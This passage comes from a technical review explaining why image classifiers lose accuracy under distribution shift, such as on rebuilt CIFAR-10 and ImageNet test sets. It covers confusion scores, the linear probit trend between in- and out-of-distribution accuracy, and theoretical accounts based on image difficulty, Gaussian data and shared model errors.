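Here p_t^j(x) is the average probability given to class j after epoch t. The confusion score is the mean of s_t(x) over all epochs. It is zero if every network is always certain of the same class, and log 10, or about 2.3, if the average probability is always equal across the ten classes. If half the networks were certain of "cat" and the other half of "dog", it would be 0.69. The calculation doesn't use the image's label.

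The table gives the mean scores and the average accuracy of ten ResNet-18 networks. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes but with images from ImageNet.

| Images | Mean confusion score | Accuracy after epoch 5 | Accuracy after epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training set | – | 91% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 test set | 0.357 | 81% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.550 | 68% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.538 | 66% | 69% |
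| CINIC-10 | 0.640 | 56% | 57% |

The networks' accuracies are low because the team trained them without distorted copies of the training images, which most published networks rely on. The gap between the old test set and CIFAR-10.1 was already 13 points after epoch 5, when the networks still got 9% of the training images wrong. Memorisation later in training therefore did not cause the gap.

Both rebuilds have fewer low-score images and more high-score images than the old test set. On low-score images, the networks had about the same error rate on the new sets as on the old one, and most of the additional errors were on high-score images. Many of these images are in greyscale, have unusual colours or backgrounds, or lack the parts that identify the object, such as a plane's wings and tail. Some have a plain white background, which is common in the training images of several classes and so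 does little to distinguish those classes.

On the low-score images they got wrong, the networks predicted the same wrong class from early in training. They classified planes over the sea as ships, dogs with pointed ears as cats, and birds with open wings against a blue sky as planes. These are the mistakes one would expect if the networks relied on spurious features. If such features had caused most of the drop in accuracy, the additional errors would have been on low-score images.

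Şimşek and colleagues also tested how well the scores predict accuracy on the new sets. They divided the old test images into 40 groups by score, measured a model's accuracy in each group, and averaged these accuracies, weighting each group by its share of the new set's images. If images with the same score are equally hard in both sets, this average should equal the model's accuracy on the new set. The predictions were best for CIFAR-10.1 and worst for CINIC-10. Scores from the earliest epochs gave predictions that were too low, scores from late epochs gave predictions that were too high, and scores from epoch 5 worked best. The team could find the best epoch only by comparing predictions with the true accuracies, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a prediction fixed in advance would be.

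Label errors probably explain some of the accuracy differences that the confusion scores do not. CIFAR-10.2 has a slightly lower mean confusion score than CIFAR-10.1, yet the ResNets were less accurate on it. Among low-score images, the networks made the fewest errors on those from CIFAR-10.1, which suggests that its labels are cleaner. Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023), in *Deephys*, present a tool that shows which images most strongly activate each unit of a network. They examined planes and dogs that a network had confused with other classes and found several mislabelled and difficult images in CIFAR-10.2. These examples do not show how common label errors are in the dataset.

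The confusion score comes from networks trained on CIFAR-10, so it cannot show whether an image is harder or only different from the training data. A high score may mean that the image is unclear or that the training set contained nothing like it. A clear photo of an unfamiliar kind of plane could score as high as a blurred photo of a familiar one.

### Models that never trained on CIFAR-10

Miller and colleagues avoided this problem by testing models trained on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. ImageNet includes the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images and limited the models' predictions to the relevant classes. This is zero-shot prediction, which means using a model on a task without training it on that task's training set.

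On CIFAR-10.2, the ImageNet models formed a separate line, with a smaller drop in accuracy from the old images to the new ones than the line for models trained on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues conclude that the drop comes partly from a bias acquired in training on CIFAR-10 and partly from the new images being harder for current methods, which they say agrees with earlier findings by Lu and colleagues.

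In an invented example, a model scores 90% on the old images. The line for CIFAR-10 models predicts 80% on the new ones, and the line for ImageNet models predicts 84%. Of the 10 points lost, 4 would come from training on CIFAR-10 (84 − 80) and 6 from harder images (90 − 84).

Neither part isolates a single effect, however. Models trained on CIFAR-10 benefit from near-duplicates of training images in the old test set, and researchers have spent years tuning such models to that test set. ImageNet models have neither advantage, so the distance between the two lines may reflect both effects as well as spurious features. Wrong labels in the new set lower every model's score, whatever its training data, which makes the images look harder than they are. These errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Miller and colleagues reached similar conclusions with CIFAR-10.1, whose labels seem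 to be cleaner.

After further training on CIFAR-10, the ImageNet models became more accurate on both test sets but lost their advantage, falling to the same line as models trained only on CIFAR-10. Pretraining on a much wider range of images made no difference to the size of the drop at a given accuracy. This is good evidence that training on CIFAR-10 itself contributes to the drop.

Miller and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images from the internet with their captions. They used CLIP zero-shot by giving it descriptions of the ten classes. Both versions were only slightly above the line for CIFAR-10 models, but they should have been on the ImageNet line if training on CIFAR-10 were the only reason for the distance between the two lines. CLIP's training data may have included copies of the old test images, which would raise its score on them, but this is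 speculation.

How much of the drop comes from each cause therefore depends on which models one compares. Results from the ImageNet models suggest that training on CIFAR-10 and tuning to its test set account for a clear part of the drop, while CLIP's results suggest that they account for little and that most of it comes from harder images. The ImageNet result is better supported because it comes from a whole line of models, while CLIP's comes from only two. But even the ImageNet models lose accuracy on the new images, so some of the drop must have causes other than training on CIFAR-10. If the human results hold up on a larger sample, the new images are harder for current networks but not for people.

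## The linear trend: how it is measured and where it holds

Recht and colleagues found the linear trend on two rebuilt test sets, using mostly convolutional networks. To see how widely it holds, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and tested them under changes ranging from artificial fog to new wildlife camera locations.

### Fitting the line

For each pair of an ID and an OOD test set, they followed the same steps:

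1. Train many models on data from one distribution, varying the type of model, the training settings, the random seed and the number of examples.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on the ID test set and on the OOD test set.
3. Convert both accuracies to the probit scale.
4. Plot each model as a point and fit a straight line.
5. Calculate R².

In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy have to be measured on the same classes. STL-10, for example, is a test set much like CIFAR-10 but with monkeys instead of frogs, so Miller's team removed both classes and restricted the models' predictions to the other nine.

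The line has the form

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = m · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + c.

The line for CIFAR-10.1 can be roughly estimated from just two of the models that Recht and colleagues tested. The best network's accuracy fell from 98.4% on the original test set to 95.5% on CIFAR-10.1, and the weakest random-features model's fell from 83.3% to 67.9%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has slope m = 1.04 and intercept c = −0.54. A Wide ResNet with an ID accuracy of 95.9% has a probit value of 1.74, so the line predicts a probit value of 1.04 × 1.74 − 0.54 = 1.27 on CIFAR-10.1, which is an accuracy of 89.8%. Its measured accuracy was 89.7%.

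### Why the scale and the error bars matter

When accuracies are plotted in percentages, a straight line fits weak models badly, so the choice of scale matters most when a plot includes both weak and strong models. On CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNetV2, Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.98 in percentages and 1.0 on the probit scale. The logit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with log(a/(1 − a)), fit as well as the probit scale.

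A good probit fit does not prove that accuracies follow this curve, because another curve can fit almost equally well. Mania and Sra, in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), fitted two straight line segments to the accuracies of 66 ImageNet models in plain percentages. The R² was 0.997, within 0.0004 of the probit fit. The probit line is still the simpler description, since it has only two fitted parameters and the two segments need at least four.

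Each point needs horizontal and vertical error bars because both test sets are samples. Miller and colleagues use 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come directly from the binomial distribution and so remain valid near 0% and 100%. The probit scale stretches the bars of accurate models, so an accurate model can look far from the line by chance. With 2,000 test images, a score of 50% is uncertain by about 2.2 points and a score of 98% by about 0.6, but on the probit scale the bar at 98% is more than twice as long as the bar at 50%.

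The error bars can also make the trend look less certain than it is. Sampling error tends to shift all the models' scores together, which moves the whole line but leaves the points close to it. Taori and colleagues refitted the line 1,000 times to random resamples of their models, which measures how much it depends on the choice of models but not on the choice of test images.

### Shifts with a linear trend

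The table gives the main results from Miller and colleagues. "Pretrained" models had trained on ImageNet before training on the wildlife photos.

| Training data | OOD test set | What changed | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | First rebuild of the test set | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | Second rebuild of the test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Same classes, images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
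| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Nine of the classes, images from ImageNet | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | Artificial fog over the old test images | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | Altered brightness of the old test images | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Rebuild of the test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | FMoW-WILDS | Later years, worst region only | 0.984 | 162 |
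| Rendered objects | YCB-Objects | New background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife photos, pretrained models | iWildCam-WILDS | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | iWildCam-WILDS | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

The trend also holds beyond rebuilt test sets, including on CINIC-10 and STL-10, whose images come from a different source, and on the satellite and wildlife photos, which come from practical applications. On CIFAR-10-C, which contains 19 kinds of artificial damage to images, the trend is clear for at least eight kinds but weak or absent for several others. It is also weak or absent for tumour images from a new hospital.

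In the satellite task, models sort images into 62 kinds of land or building use. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD images from 2016 to 2018. The ID score is average accuracy, while the OOD score is the model's lowest accuracy across five world regions, usually the one for Africa. When both scores are average accuracy, R² is still at least 0.98.

The trend may not hold for other scores. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) calls the trend a useful heuristic for choosing models, but reports that worst-group accuracy on ID data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy on OOD data when the mix of labels from each data source changed.

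The trend can also appear in tasks other than classification, such as pose estimation, where the model estimates an object's position and orientation from a computer-generated image. An estimate counts as correct if it places the object's points, on average, within a tenth of the object's diameter of their true positions. The table's R² of 0.975 comes from the paper's main summary, but the paper's appendix gives 0.99.

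The wildlife results are the hardest to interpret because their score, macro F1, is noisy. For each species, F1 combines the share of the model's identifications that are right with the share of that species' photos that it finds. Macro F1 averages these values, so rare species count as much as common ones, and many species in the wildlife test have ten or fewer photos. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of trends in tabular data, also uses macro F1, because accuracy can be too insensitive when some classes are much rarer than others.

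Noise could explain much of the low R² for models trained from scratch. In a set of runs with the same regularisation, every model's error bars crossed the fitted line except those of AlexNet trained from scratch, which fell slightly below it. This is weak evidence for a trend because Miller and colleagues calculated the error bars with an approximate method that tends to make them too wide. An R² of 0.536 could result from a close relationship obscured by measurement noise or from a loose relationship.

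### What moves a model along the line

To find out which training choices affect the trend, Miller and colleagues took three methods with low, medium and high accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ridge regression is a simple linear method that they applied directly to the pixels. The other two were random features and a ResNet. They varied each method systematically and compared the results with the line they had already fitted to the larger collection of models:

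- **Architecture and model size.** They used between one and 16,384 random features, and ResNets with 18 to 101 layers.
- **Regularisation and optimisation.** They varied the penalties that discourage large parameter values over many orders of magnitude, and also changed the ResNets' learning rate and momentum.
- **Training time.** They tested each ResNet after every one of 350 epochs.
- **Amount of training data.** They trained on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 images.

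All these choices changed ID accuracy, often by a lot, but the models stayed on the same line. R² was above 0.99 for CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and artificial fog. Similar experiments on satellite images gave an R² above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for accuracy in the worst region. The pose estimation experiments varied only the amount of training data and gave an R² of 0.98.

A ResNet that stops training early therefore has about the same OOD accuracy as a fully trained but weaker model with the same ID accuracy. More training or more data of the same kind improves OOD accuracy only by the amount the line predicts from the gain in ID accuracy. Test scores from one network's training run are not independent, so they are weaker evidence than scores from the same number of separate models. The agreement between the three methods is stronger evidence than these scores.

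Taori and colleagues found the same for ImageNetV2 when they reduced the ImageNet training set by factors of up to 32 and, separately, trained models on 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. Accuracy changed, but the models did not rise above the line. Both experiments only removed data from a single source, and training on data from elsewhere can move a model off the line.

Regularisation also affected the trend in one of Miller's experiments. Pretrained wildlife models with weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, tended to lie above the line for models without it. But the models with the highest ID and OOD scores used no weight decay.

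Methods very different from deep networks also follow the CIFAR-10 line. They include nearest-neighbour classifiers, kernel machines (which classify an image by its similarity to the training images, computed with a fixed formula) and random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees). Miller and colleagues gave all of them raw pixels, so none could learn visual features layer by layer as a deep network does. An explanation of the trend based on how deep networks learn would therefore leave out many of the models on the line.

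The evidence from ImageNet is more mixed. Miller's team fitted the line only to standard networks, then extended it to much weaker classical models. The line predicted these models' accuracy fairly well on ImageNetV2, on one of two collections of video frames, and on sketches and other artistic renditions. It did less well on the other video collection and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual poses and settings.

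### The wider comparison on ImageNet

Taori and colleagues had already looked for the trend by testing 204 published ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Many of the conditions are artificial changes to the test images, such as blur, but the team was mainly interested in unmodified photographs. They fitted each line on the logit scale, using only the 78 standard models, which were trained on the usual ImageNet training set without any method meant to increase robustness.

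The linear fit had an r² of 1.00 after rounding on ImageNetV2. It had an r² of 0.95 on both ObjectNet, which shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a set of video frames covering 30 broad classes. On YTBB-Robust, which has frames from YouTube videos in 24 broad classes, r² was 0.83. Taori and colleagues suggest that the fit was weaker there because YTBB-Robust's categories match ImageNet's poorly and because the video test sets are small. Size alone doesn't convincingly explain the weaker fit, because YTBB-Robust has 2,530 images and ImageNet-Vid-Robust has only 1,109. Sketches and artistic renditions showed broadly similar trends, but the trend bent sharply on a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them.

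These lines provide a baseline for judging individual models. Effective robustness is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however large its drop in accuracy.

Some papers define effective robustness differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. The two definitions rank models the same way if their ID accuracies are equal, but otherwise they may disagree. On CIFAR-10.1, the Wide ResNet keeps 94% of its ID accuracy and the older cudaconvnet keeps 88%, so the Wide ResNet looks much more robust by the ratio, even though both models are within a point of the line.

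### What a high R² establishes

A high R² means that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy well across the models in the plot. For shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, Miller and colleagues conjecture that every model trained in the standard way on ID data alone has a true OOD accuracy within one percentage point of the value on the line. This is stricter than a high R², which does not limit the error for the worst-fitting model. They present it as a hypothesis that their experiments support but do not prove.

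Individual models can fall about a point from the ImageNetV2 trend line even with an r² of 1.00. In Taori and colleagues' results, ResNet-50 is 0.8 points below the line and GoogLeNet is 1.0 point above it. Sampling error on 10,000 images can produce differences of this size, but they are large enough to change the order of similar models. ResNet-50 beats DenseNet-169 by half a point on the original test set and falls slightly behind it on the new one. The trend therefore predicts rank well when models differ by several points, but poorly when they differ by a fraction of a point.

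The size of the drop can vary widely at the same R². CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10 both have R² values above 0.99, but the ResNets that Şimşek and colleagues trained lost more than twice as much accuracy on CINIC-10 as on CIFAR-10.1.

A high R² doesn't identify the cause of the drop either. Suppose a new test set is exactly like the old one except that 10% of its labels, chosen at random, are wrong. If no model happens to predict the wrong labels, each will score exactly 90% of its old accuracy. Plotted as percentages, the scores will form a perfect line even though the images are no harder. Harder images could also produce a line.

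The trend may also fail for models unlike those in the plot. Miller and colleagues describe an easy way to construct an exception by mixing a good classifier with random guessing. Suppose a program uses the Wide ResNet for half of the images and guesses among the ten classes for the rest. Its accuracy is about 53% on CIFAR-10 and about 50% on CIFAR-10.1, where the rough probit line predicts 32%. Its effective robustness is 18 points, but it is much less accurate than the Wide ResNet on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also check whether a method raises OOD accuracy itself.

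Retraining part of a model on the new data can also change the relationship. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), researchers took 20 ImageNet networks and trained only a new final layer for each of nine other datasets. Predictions of the networks' performance based on ID accuracy were right 37% of the time, compared with 73% for predictions based on the geometry of the networks' internal representations. This is a reason not to use the lines from Miller and colleagues to choose a network for retraining, though it doesn't contradict their results, because their models had no training on the OOD data.

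## Explanations from the data: difficulty and Gaussian models

Nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and deep networks work very differently, yet they fall on the same CIFAR-10 line. The line may therefore come from the data rather than from how models learn. Several groups have explored this idea mathematically by making a few simple assumptions about the data and working out when those assumptions lead to a line.

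### From easy and hard images to a scale of difficulty

In their 2018 study of CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues divided images into easy and hard ones and treated the new test set as having a different mix of the two. Suppose, for example, that every model gets all the easy images right, and that 20% of the old images and 34% of the new ones are hard. A model that gets three quarters of the hard images right scores 80 + 15 = 95% on the old set and 66 + 25.5 = 91.5% on the new one. Each extra point of accuracy on hard images adds 0.2 points to the old score and 0.34 to the new one, so the models lie on a line with a slope of 1.7, close to the measured slope of 1.69.

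But this line is straight when accuracies are plotted as percentages, and real accuracies fit a straight line better on the probit scale. Miller and colleagues also point out that nobody knows which CIFAR-10.1 images would count as easy or hard.

In 2019, Recht and colleagues replaced the two groups with a continuous scale, using three assumptions:

- Each image has a difficulty τ. Within a test set, difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean t and variance v.
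- Each trained model has a skill s, a single number that is the same for every image.
- The probability that the model classifies the image correctly is Φ(s − τ). It is 50% when skill equals difficulty and 84% when skill is one unit higher.

To get a model's accuracy on the whole test set, one averages Φ(s − τ) over the images. Φ(s − τ) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is at most s − τ, or equivalently that Z + τ is at most s. For a randomly chosen image, Z and τ are independent normal variables, so their sum is also normal, with mean t and variance v + 1. Therefore

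accuracy = Φ((s − t) / √(v + 1)).

Taking the probit of both sides removes Φ and leaves (s − t)/√(v + 1), which is a linear function of skill. On another test set the model has the same skill, but the images have a different mean and variance. With subscripts 1 and 2 for the old and new sets, eliminating s gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = √((v₁ + 1)/(v₂ + 1)) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (t₁ − t₂)/√(v₂ + 1).

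This is a straight line. Its slope depends only on how much difficulty varies within each set, and raising the mean difficulty of the new set moves the whole line down. The table shows two examples in which the old set has a variance of 1.

| Old accuracy | New accuracy if mean difficulty rises by 0.5 | New accuracy if the variance rises from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 58% |
| 80% | 69% | 75% |
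| 90% | 82% | 85% |

When only the mean difficulty rises, the probit slope is exactly 1, and every model's probit accuracy falls by 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. The same scores have an average slope of about 1.2 when plotted as untransformed accuracies, so a rise in mean difficulty alone can produce a slope above 1 on those axes.

The same effect can explain most of the difference between the slopes of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet, because models were already more accurate on CIFAR-10. Suppose every model's accuracy drops by 0.5 on the probit scale. The average slope in percentages is then 1.8 between original accuracies of 85% and 98%, roughly the range of the CIFAR-10 models, and 1.2 between 57% and 83%, the range of the ImageNet networks.

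### Testing the difficulty account

Recht and colleagues stress that they do not offer this as the true explanation. They chose Φ because it makes the calculation easy, and several other S-shaped curves also produce a linear relationship.

The straight line is also weak evidence for the account, because the formula can produce any line that slopes upwards. The line doesn't determine the difficulties either, because a downward shift of 0.35 could come from a variance of 1 and a rise of 0.5 in mean difficulty, or from a variance of 3 and a rise of 0.7.

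A better test is to look at individual images. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) defines an image's accuracy profile as the probability that a model classifies it correctly, plotted against the model's overall accuracy. If each model has one skill and each image one difficulty, every profile must rise, so an image that better models get wrong more often would contradict this account. For example, if the difficulty of the test images has a variance of 1, models with 60% overall accuracy would be right 64% of the time on an image of average difficulty, and models with 90% would be right 97% of the time. On an image two units harder, the figures would be 5% and 43%.

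The account also implies that two models with the same accuracy on the old test set have the same skill, and so the same accuracy on the new one. This is false for CIFAR-10.2, where models trained only on ImageNet fall on a separate line. The difficulty of an image must therefore depend partly on the training data. A single scale of difficulty may still be a good approximation for models trained on the same images.

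### The Gaussian theorem

Miller and colleagues start from a distribution of inputs instead of postulating difficulties. Their model has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, and each input x is a point in d-dimensional space. Inputs from one class are scattered around a centre μ and those from the other around −μ. Both classes follow isotropic Gaussian distributions, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction.

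A linear classifier has a weight vector θ and predicts the class from the sign of θ·x. For inputs from the class centred on μ, θ·x is normally distributed with mean θ·μ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The probability that it is positive, and the prediction therefore correct, is

accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)).

The other class gives the same result by symmetry. The probit of the accuracy is thus the distance from a class centre to the decision boundary, in standard deviations. Here the probit scale follows from the Gaussian data, whereas Recht's team assumed it.

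The distribution shift changes the centre to αμ + βΔ and the standard deviation to γσ. An α below 1 moves the two classes closer together, and a γ above 1 spreads each of them out. Δ is a vector of length 1 that points in a random direction, and β sets how far the centre moves that way. Substituting the new values into the formula for accuracy gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

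Without the last term, every classifier would lie exactly on a line of slope α/γ. The last term depends on how far Δ points along the classifier's own direction, and in high dimensions that is hardly at all. The squared components of Δ along d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and a typical component is about 1/√d. Theorem 1 makes this precise. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's distance from the line on the probit scale is at most

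(β/(γσ)) · √(2 log(2/δ)/d).

In their simulation, Miller and colleagues used d = 100,000, σ = 0.032, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. With these values, the line gives an OOD accuracy of 81.5% for a classifier with 90% ID accuracy. The typical deviation from this line is 0.05 on the probit scale, or about 1.3 percentage points. With 95% probability the deviation is at most 0.14, which puts the OOD accuracy between 78% and 85%. With 1,000 dimensions and the other values unchanged, the same bound would only place OOD accuracy between 32% and 99%.

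The guarantee weakens only slowly as the number of classifiers grows. For it to hold for 1,000 classifiers at once with 95% probability, the limit has to rise from 0.14 to 0.23.

The simulated logistic and ridge regression classifiers followed the predicted line. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests did too, although the theorem does not cover them because they are not linear. Miller and colleagues suggest that a similar analysis might apply if the boundaries these methods learn are nearly linear in this setting.

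### What happens when the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the classifiers and that the covariance, which describes the shape of each cloud, changes at most in scale. Miller and colleagues dropped these assumptions in turn.

**An adversary chooses the direction.** If someone who knows the classifier picks Δ to point against it, θ·Δ/‖θ‖ is no longer close to zero. In the simulation, the team aimed the shift at one classifier and reduced the length of Δ from 1 to 0.03. This still lowered that classifier's OOD accuracy by 0.47 on the probit scale. If its ID accuracy were 90%, its OOD accuracy would be about 66% instead of 81.5%. Adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a model, show the same pattern. Networks trained to resist one standard attack on CIFAR-10 reached about 65% accuracy under that attack and 91% on unaltered images.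 Ordinary networks get 0% to 10% under the same attack, however well they do on unaltered images.

**The training data contain information about the shift.** A classifier trained partly on data that resemble the OOD data can learn something about Δ and land above the line. The team simulated this by adding 50 or 100 examples from a third distribution close to the OOD one. OOD accuracy rose, ID accuracy fell, and the classifiers fell roughly on a separate line for each amount of extra data. The separate line for ImageNet models on CIFAR-10.2 fits this explanation, since those models were trained on other images.

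**The covariance changes shape.** If the original clouds are narrow in some directions and wide in others, a shift that adds the same amount of noise in every direction has little effect on the wide directions but obscures the signal in the narrow ones. In the simulation, 490 of 500 coordinates had a variance of 1/2, the other ten had a variance of 1/200, and the added noise had a variance of 1/8. With these values, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy falls to 87% if it uses only the wide coordinates and to 60% if it uses only the narrow ones.

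No single line can describe both classifiers. Penalising large weights helps here because it discourages a classifier from relying heavily on the narrow directions. The line would be preserved only if the added noise varied across directions in the same proportions as the data, and Miller and colleagues found a much clearer trend when they matched the noise to the covariance of CIFAR-10 images.

High dimensions matter only because of the random direction Δ. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, note that a pure change of scale puts every linear classifier exactly on the line of slope α/γ, for any number of dimensions and any covariance shape. When the direction of the class centres or the shape of the covariance changes, the result requires further conditions, which hold only in the limit of many dimensions.

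### Theories that include training

Theorem 1 applies to any linear classifier chosen independently of the shift, trained or not. Other theories predict which models training would produce and how their errors change. The first is about regression, where a model predicts a number and its error is the average squared difference from the true value.

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) studies networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a linear function of the input plus noise. The shift changes the covariance of the inputs but not the relation between input and target. The results are exact in the limit where the number of training examples n, the input dimension and the number of random features N grow in proportion.

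If there are more features than training examples and no regularisation, the ID and OOD errors have the forms

ID error = A + B · n/(N − n),

OOD error = A′ + B′ · n/(N − n),

where A, B, A′ and B′ do not depend on N. Adding features lowers both errors through the same factor, which is 1 with twice as many features as examples and 0.1 with eleven times as many. Networks of different sizes therefore lie on a straight line of slope B′/B. The line survives approximately when there is some regularisation. With fewer features than examples, the relationship becomes strongly curved.

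Tripuraneni and colleagues also show that the slope depends on whether the shift is hard or easy. They call a shift hard if the new data vary relatively more in directions where the training data varied little, since the model has had less chance to learn how those directions affect the target. A shift is easy if the new data vary relatively more in directions where the training data varied a lot. If the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, the slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones.

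To support their theory, they plot the accuracy of ImageNet models on greyscale images, where the slope is above 1, and on TopImages, the easiest version of ImageNetV2, where it is below 1. This is weak evidence, because a change in mean difficulty would produce the same pattern. If every model gained 0.1 on the probit scale, the slope in percentages between old accuracies of 57% and 83% would be 0.94. The theory also concerns squared error, not the share of correct labels.

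*Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022) studies linear models for regression and classification, trained with a penalty on large weights, again with Gaussian inputs and in the limit of many dimensions. As Baek and colleagues describe the result, the trained weights in this limit behave like a mixture of the ideal weights and random noise. The proportions depend on the amount of training data and the strength of the penalty. A larger share of the ideal weights reduces both ID and OOD error, so the models lie on a rising curve.

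The curve is a straight line for squared error, but not necessarily for classification. Under certain changes in the scale of the features, though, transformed classification error rates do follow a straight line, much like the probit trend. LeJeune and colleagues conclude that the lines in regression come from a change in the subspace that the features occupy, meaning the set of directions in which they vary, while those in classification come from a change in the features' scale.

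In a simplified regression example, training data are unlimited and the true weights β lie entirely within the subspace of the training inputs. The penalty then multiplies the learned weights by a factor k between 0 and 1. The ID error is (1 − k)²‖β‖² plus a constant for noise. The OOD error has the same form, but it uses only the part of β within the new subspace and has its own constant. Both errors are linear in (1 − k)², so they are linear in each other as the penalty varies.

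LeJeune's team checked whether this theory fits real networks. They measured the squared error of object positions predicted by detectors trained on the photo collection COCO 2017, both on that collection and on another, VOC 2012. The two errors were roughly linearly related. In one of the detectors, YOLOv5, 100 of 512 directions accounted for about 96% of the variation in the features on each collection. The two sets of directions had a similarity of 0.855, where 1 means identical, which makes the subspace assumption plausible for that detector. However, the theory assumes fixed features, while each detector learned its own.

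### How well the theories fit real images

On real images, models trained by very different methods often fall on the same line. The theory of LeJeune and colleagues does not explain this, because it gives different curves for different classes of training method. The work of Tripuraneni and colleagues doesn't explain it either, because it varies only the size of one kind of network. Theorem 1 comes closer because it holds however the classifiers were obtained, but it covers only linear ones.

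The rebuilt test sets also produce a different line from the Gaussian model. In Theorem 1 the line always passes through 50% on both axes, because a classifier at chance on the old data is also at chance on the new data. PNASNet's accuracy fell from 82.9% on the original ImageNet images to 72.2% on ImageNetV2. A probit line through that point and the 50% point would predict that AlexNet, with 56.5% on the old images, gets 54% on the new ones, but it got 44%. The comparison is loose because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the theorem only two. Still, the observed line has a slope near 1 and lies well below the diagonal, which looks more like a rise in mean difficulty than a change in the distance between two Gaussians.

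Miller and colleagues acknowledge that neither their theorem nor the skill-and-difficulty account can predict which real datasets will produce a line. Predicting this would require measuring the difficulty of the images, or the relevant changes in their distribution, before testing any models. At present, researchers can only infer t, v, α and γ from the line these quantities are supposed to explain. The covariance argument is the most useful part of the theory so far because it led to an experiment that could have failed. It does not explain why artificial fog preserves the trend on CIFAR-10, which Miller and colleagues leave as an open question.

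The relevant covariance may be that of a model's features rather than that of the pixels. Baek and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal features of a CLIP model and tested them on the 19 kinds of damage in CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy followed a line with an R² of 0.93 even under Gaussian noise, where Miller's team had found one of the weakest trends. The classifiers all used the same features, so they were more alike than the models in the earlier experiment, which alone could have tightened the fit. But the result also suggests that whether a shift produces a line depends on both the images and how models represent them.

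## Explanations from the models: shared errors

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra derive the linear trend from how models' errors overlap, without assuming anything about the shape of the data. They show that models' accuracies on the old and new test sets must lie near a line if two conditions hold. First, more accurate models correctly classify nearly every example that less accurate models do. Second, the shift only moderately changes how often each combination of models is correct.

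### Dominance probability

The dominance probability of two models is the probability, on the old data, that the less accurate one is right and the more accurate one is wrong:

P(less accurate model right, more accurate model wrong).

If the dominance probability is zero, the better model correctly classifies every example that the weaker one does. Mania and Sra call a set of models ordered if this holds for every pair. The examples then form a single scale of difficulty, and each model is right up to some point on the scale and wrong beyond it. By contrast, two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% and independent errors would have a dominance probability of 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%.

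Mania and Sra found dominance probabilities below 9% for every pair among 66 ImageNet models, and below 5% for 76% of pairs. The probabilities were lower for pairs that differed more in accuracy. Among 30 CIFAR-10 models, every pair had a dominance probability below 8%.

Arithmetic partly explains such values, since a dominance probability cannot exceed the better model's error rate. But Mania and colleagues also measured 85% agreement between ImageNet models, compared with the 62% expected if errors were independent. The share of images on which exactly one of two models is right equals the difference in their accuracies plus twice the dominance probability. The additional 23 points of agreement therefore mean that dominance probabilities are on average 11.5 points lower than they would be with independent errors.

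### Closeness of the two distributions

For any three models, an example has one of eight patterns, depending on which of them get it right. Two patterns, "all right" and "all wrong", have no effect on how straight the line is. If some images that every model gets right give way to images that every model gets wrong, all three accuracies fall by the same amount. The closeness condition therefore covers only the other six patterns. If a pattern A has probability P(A) on the old data and Q(A) on the new data, the condition is

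(1 − δ₁) · P(A) − ν₁ ≤ Q(A) ≤ (1 + δ₂) · P(A) + ν₂.

The δs limit the relative change, and the νs allow a small absolute change on top of it, which matters mainly for rare patterns. The same four numbers must work for every set of three models. Unlike total variation distance, closeness does not limit a drop in accuracy that all models share.

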